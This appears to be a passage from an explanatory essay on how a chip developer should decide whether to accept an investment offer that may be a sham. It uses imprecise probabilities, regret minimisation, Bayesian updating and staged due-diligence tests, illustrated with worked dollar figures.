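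Suppose an outsider offers to buy a developer's used chips, which are equally likely to be sound or faulty. Sound chips are worth $100 million to the developer and $120 million to the outsider, while faulty chips are worth nothing to either. If neither side knows which they are, they can trade at $55 million, and the developer gains $5 million on average. But if the outsider knows that the developer has tested the chips, it will expect the developer to sell for less than $100 million only if they are faulty. It won't pay $100 million or more either, because the chips are worth only $60 million to it on average. The deal fails, and the developer loses its $5 million average gain because of the test. It can get this gain back if it can prove to the outsider what the test found.

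### What if the probabilities are guesses?

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody knows whether the investor is 60% likely to be sincere. Developers receive few offers of this kind, and they may never learn whether the ones they refused were shams. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises the "incredible certitude" of exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions. One cause he lists is choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance. An executive who wants the investor's money could do this by setting the probability at 90%, since accepting without a check would then come out as the best reply.

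One option is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose the developer's security team thinks the investor is 30% likely to be sincere and its finance team thinks 80%. At 30%, the check is worth $3 million, compared with $2 million for the conditional reply and nothing for refusing. At 80%, it is worth $58 million, compared with $47 million for the conditional reply and $40 million for engaging. The check is also the best reply at every probability in between, so the two teams can agree to hire the investigators even if they disagree about how likely the investor is to be sincere.

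This is an example of the unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if the first does better at every probability in the range (Hill 2018, *Decision under Uncertainty*). Few people dispute the rule's recommendations, but it often doesn't give one. Suppose the range is 20% to 70%.

| Reply ($ million) | Value at 20% | Value at 70% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | −140 | 10 | 140 |
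| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Check first | −8 | 47 | 8 |
| Conditional reply | −7 | 38 | 9 |

The unanimity rule excludes engaging, because the check is better at every probability in the range, but it doesn't determine which of the other three replies to choose. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several rules for such cases. One of them, E-admissibility, keeps only options that are best at some probability in the range. This also excludes the conditional reply, because at every probability either the check or refusing is better. The developer still has to choose between those two.

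### Worst cases and regret

A cautious developer could choose the reply with the best worst case, which here is refusing, because it can't do worse than zero. But this rule can be absurdly cautious. Hill gives the example of an urn of black and white balls in completely unknown proportions. Someone who follows the rule and wants to draw a black ball would choose an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones instead, because the unknown urn might contain no black balls.

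The rule also gives developers little reason to investigate. If the range includes a 0% chance that the investor is sincere, the worst case of any check is that the developer pays for it and learns that it should have refused the offer. A developer following the rule would therefore reject even a perfect check that cost a dollar. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) makes a similar criticism, that the worst-case rule often leads to the same decision whatever the data from a trial are.

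That paper favours minimising the largest regret, at least when the decision maker has no credible prior. Regret is the difference between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned. In the table, refusing has a regret of $47 million if the probability is really 70%, because the check would have earned that much. The check's regret is never above $8 million, so it is the best choice under this rule.

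The developer could use this rule even without a prior. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) applies it to games in which a player has no probabilities for the other side's type. If the probability that the investor is sincere could be anything from 0 to 100%, the largest regrets are $200 million for engaging, $100 million for refusing, $35 million for the conditional reply and $30 million for the check. One weakness of the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others it selects.

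A developer that judges offers one at a time can also miss a guaranteed profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses an example with coin bets, which also works with two business deals. The first earns $15 million if Congress restricts chip exports and loses $10 million if it doesn't. The second does the reverse. A developer that has no idea what Congress will do and follows the worst-case rule would refuse each deal. But accepting both guarantees a $5 million profit, so a developer should consider related offers together.

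Hill favours widening the range as the stakes rise, so that a developer needs more confidence in its beliefs before relying on them for a larger decision. The developer might use its best guess of 60% for a small purchase but the full range of 20% to 70% for a deal that could bankrupt it. This seems sensible, although someone still has to decide how wide each range should be.

### Starting with cheap tests

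A good check can make an uncertain prior matter much less. Suppose the developer starts with the range of 20% to 70%. If the investigators clear the investor, Bayes' rule moves the range to between 69% and 95%, entirely above the two-thirds threshold. If they don't, the range falls to between 3% and 21%. Either way, the developer knows what to do, even though it still can't give an exact probability.

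This doesn't work if the starting range runs from 0% to 100%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, updating every probability in that range produces the same range again, so the developer could never learn anything. The developer has to rule out the extremes before evidence can help.

The developer can save money by starting with a cheaper test. Suppose it first spends $1 million confirming who the investor's backers are and whether its negotiator has authority to sign. 95% of sincere investors pass, and so do half of shams. The developer refuses those that fail and hires the investigators only for those that pass. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, this is worth

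0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 − 0.77 × 10 − 1 = $38.6 million,

where 0.77 is the share of investors that pass the first test. The investigators alone were worth $36 million. The improvement is larger when the developer is more suspicious. At a prior of 30%, the two tests together are worth $11.3 million, compared with $3 million for the investigators alone. Above about 74%, the developer should skip the cheap test, because it turns away too many sincere investors.

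A cheap test also helps a developer that isn't sure whether to investigate. Without the test, hiring investigators is worthwhile only if the investor is at least 27% likely to be sincere. Running the test first lowers that threshold to about 18%.

The two tests may not be independent, however, because a sham investor that can fool the investigators with forged documents can probably pass the cheap test too. If every sham that would fool the investigators also passed the cheap test, the two tests together would be worth $34.6 million at the original 60%, slightly less than the investigators alone. The cheap test should therefore use different evidence from the investigators. If they will mostly be reading the investor's documents, for example, the cheap test could be a call to the investor's bank.
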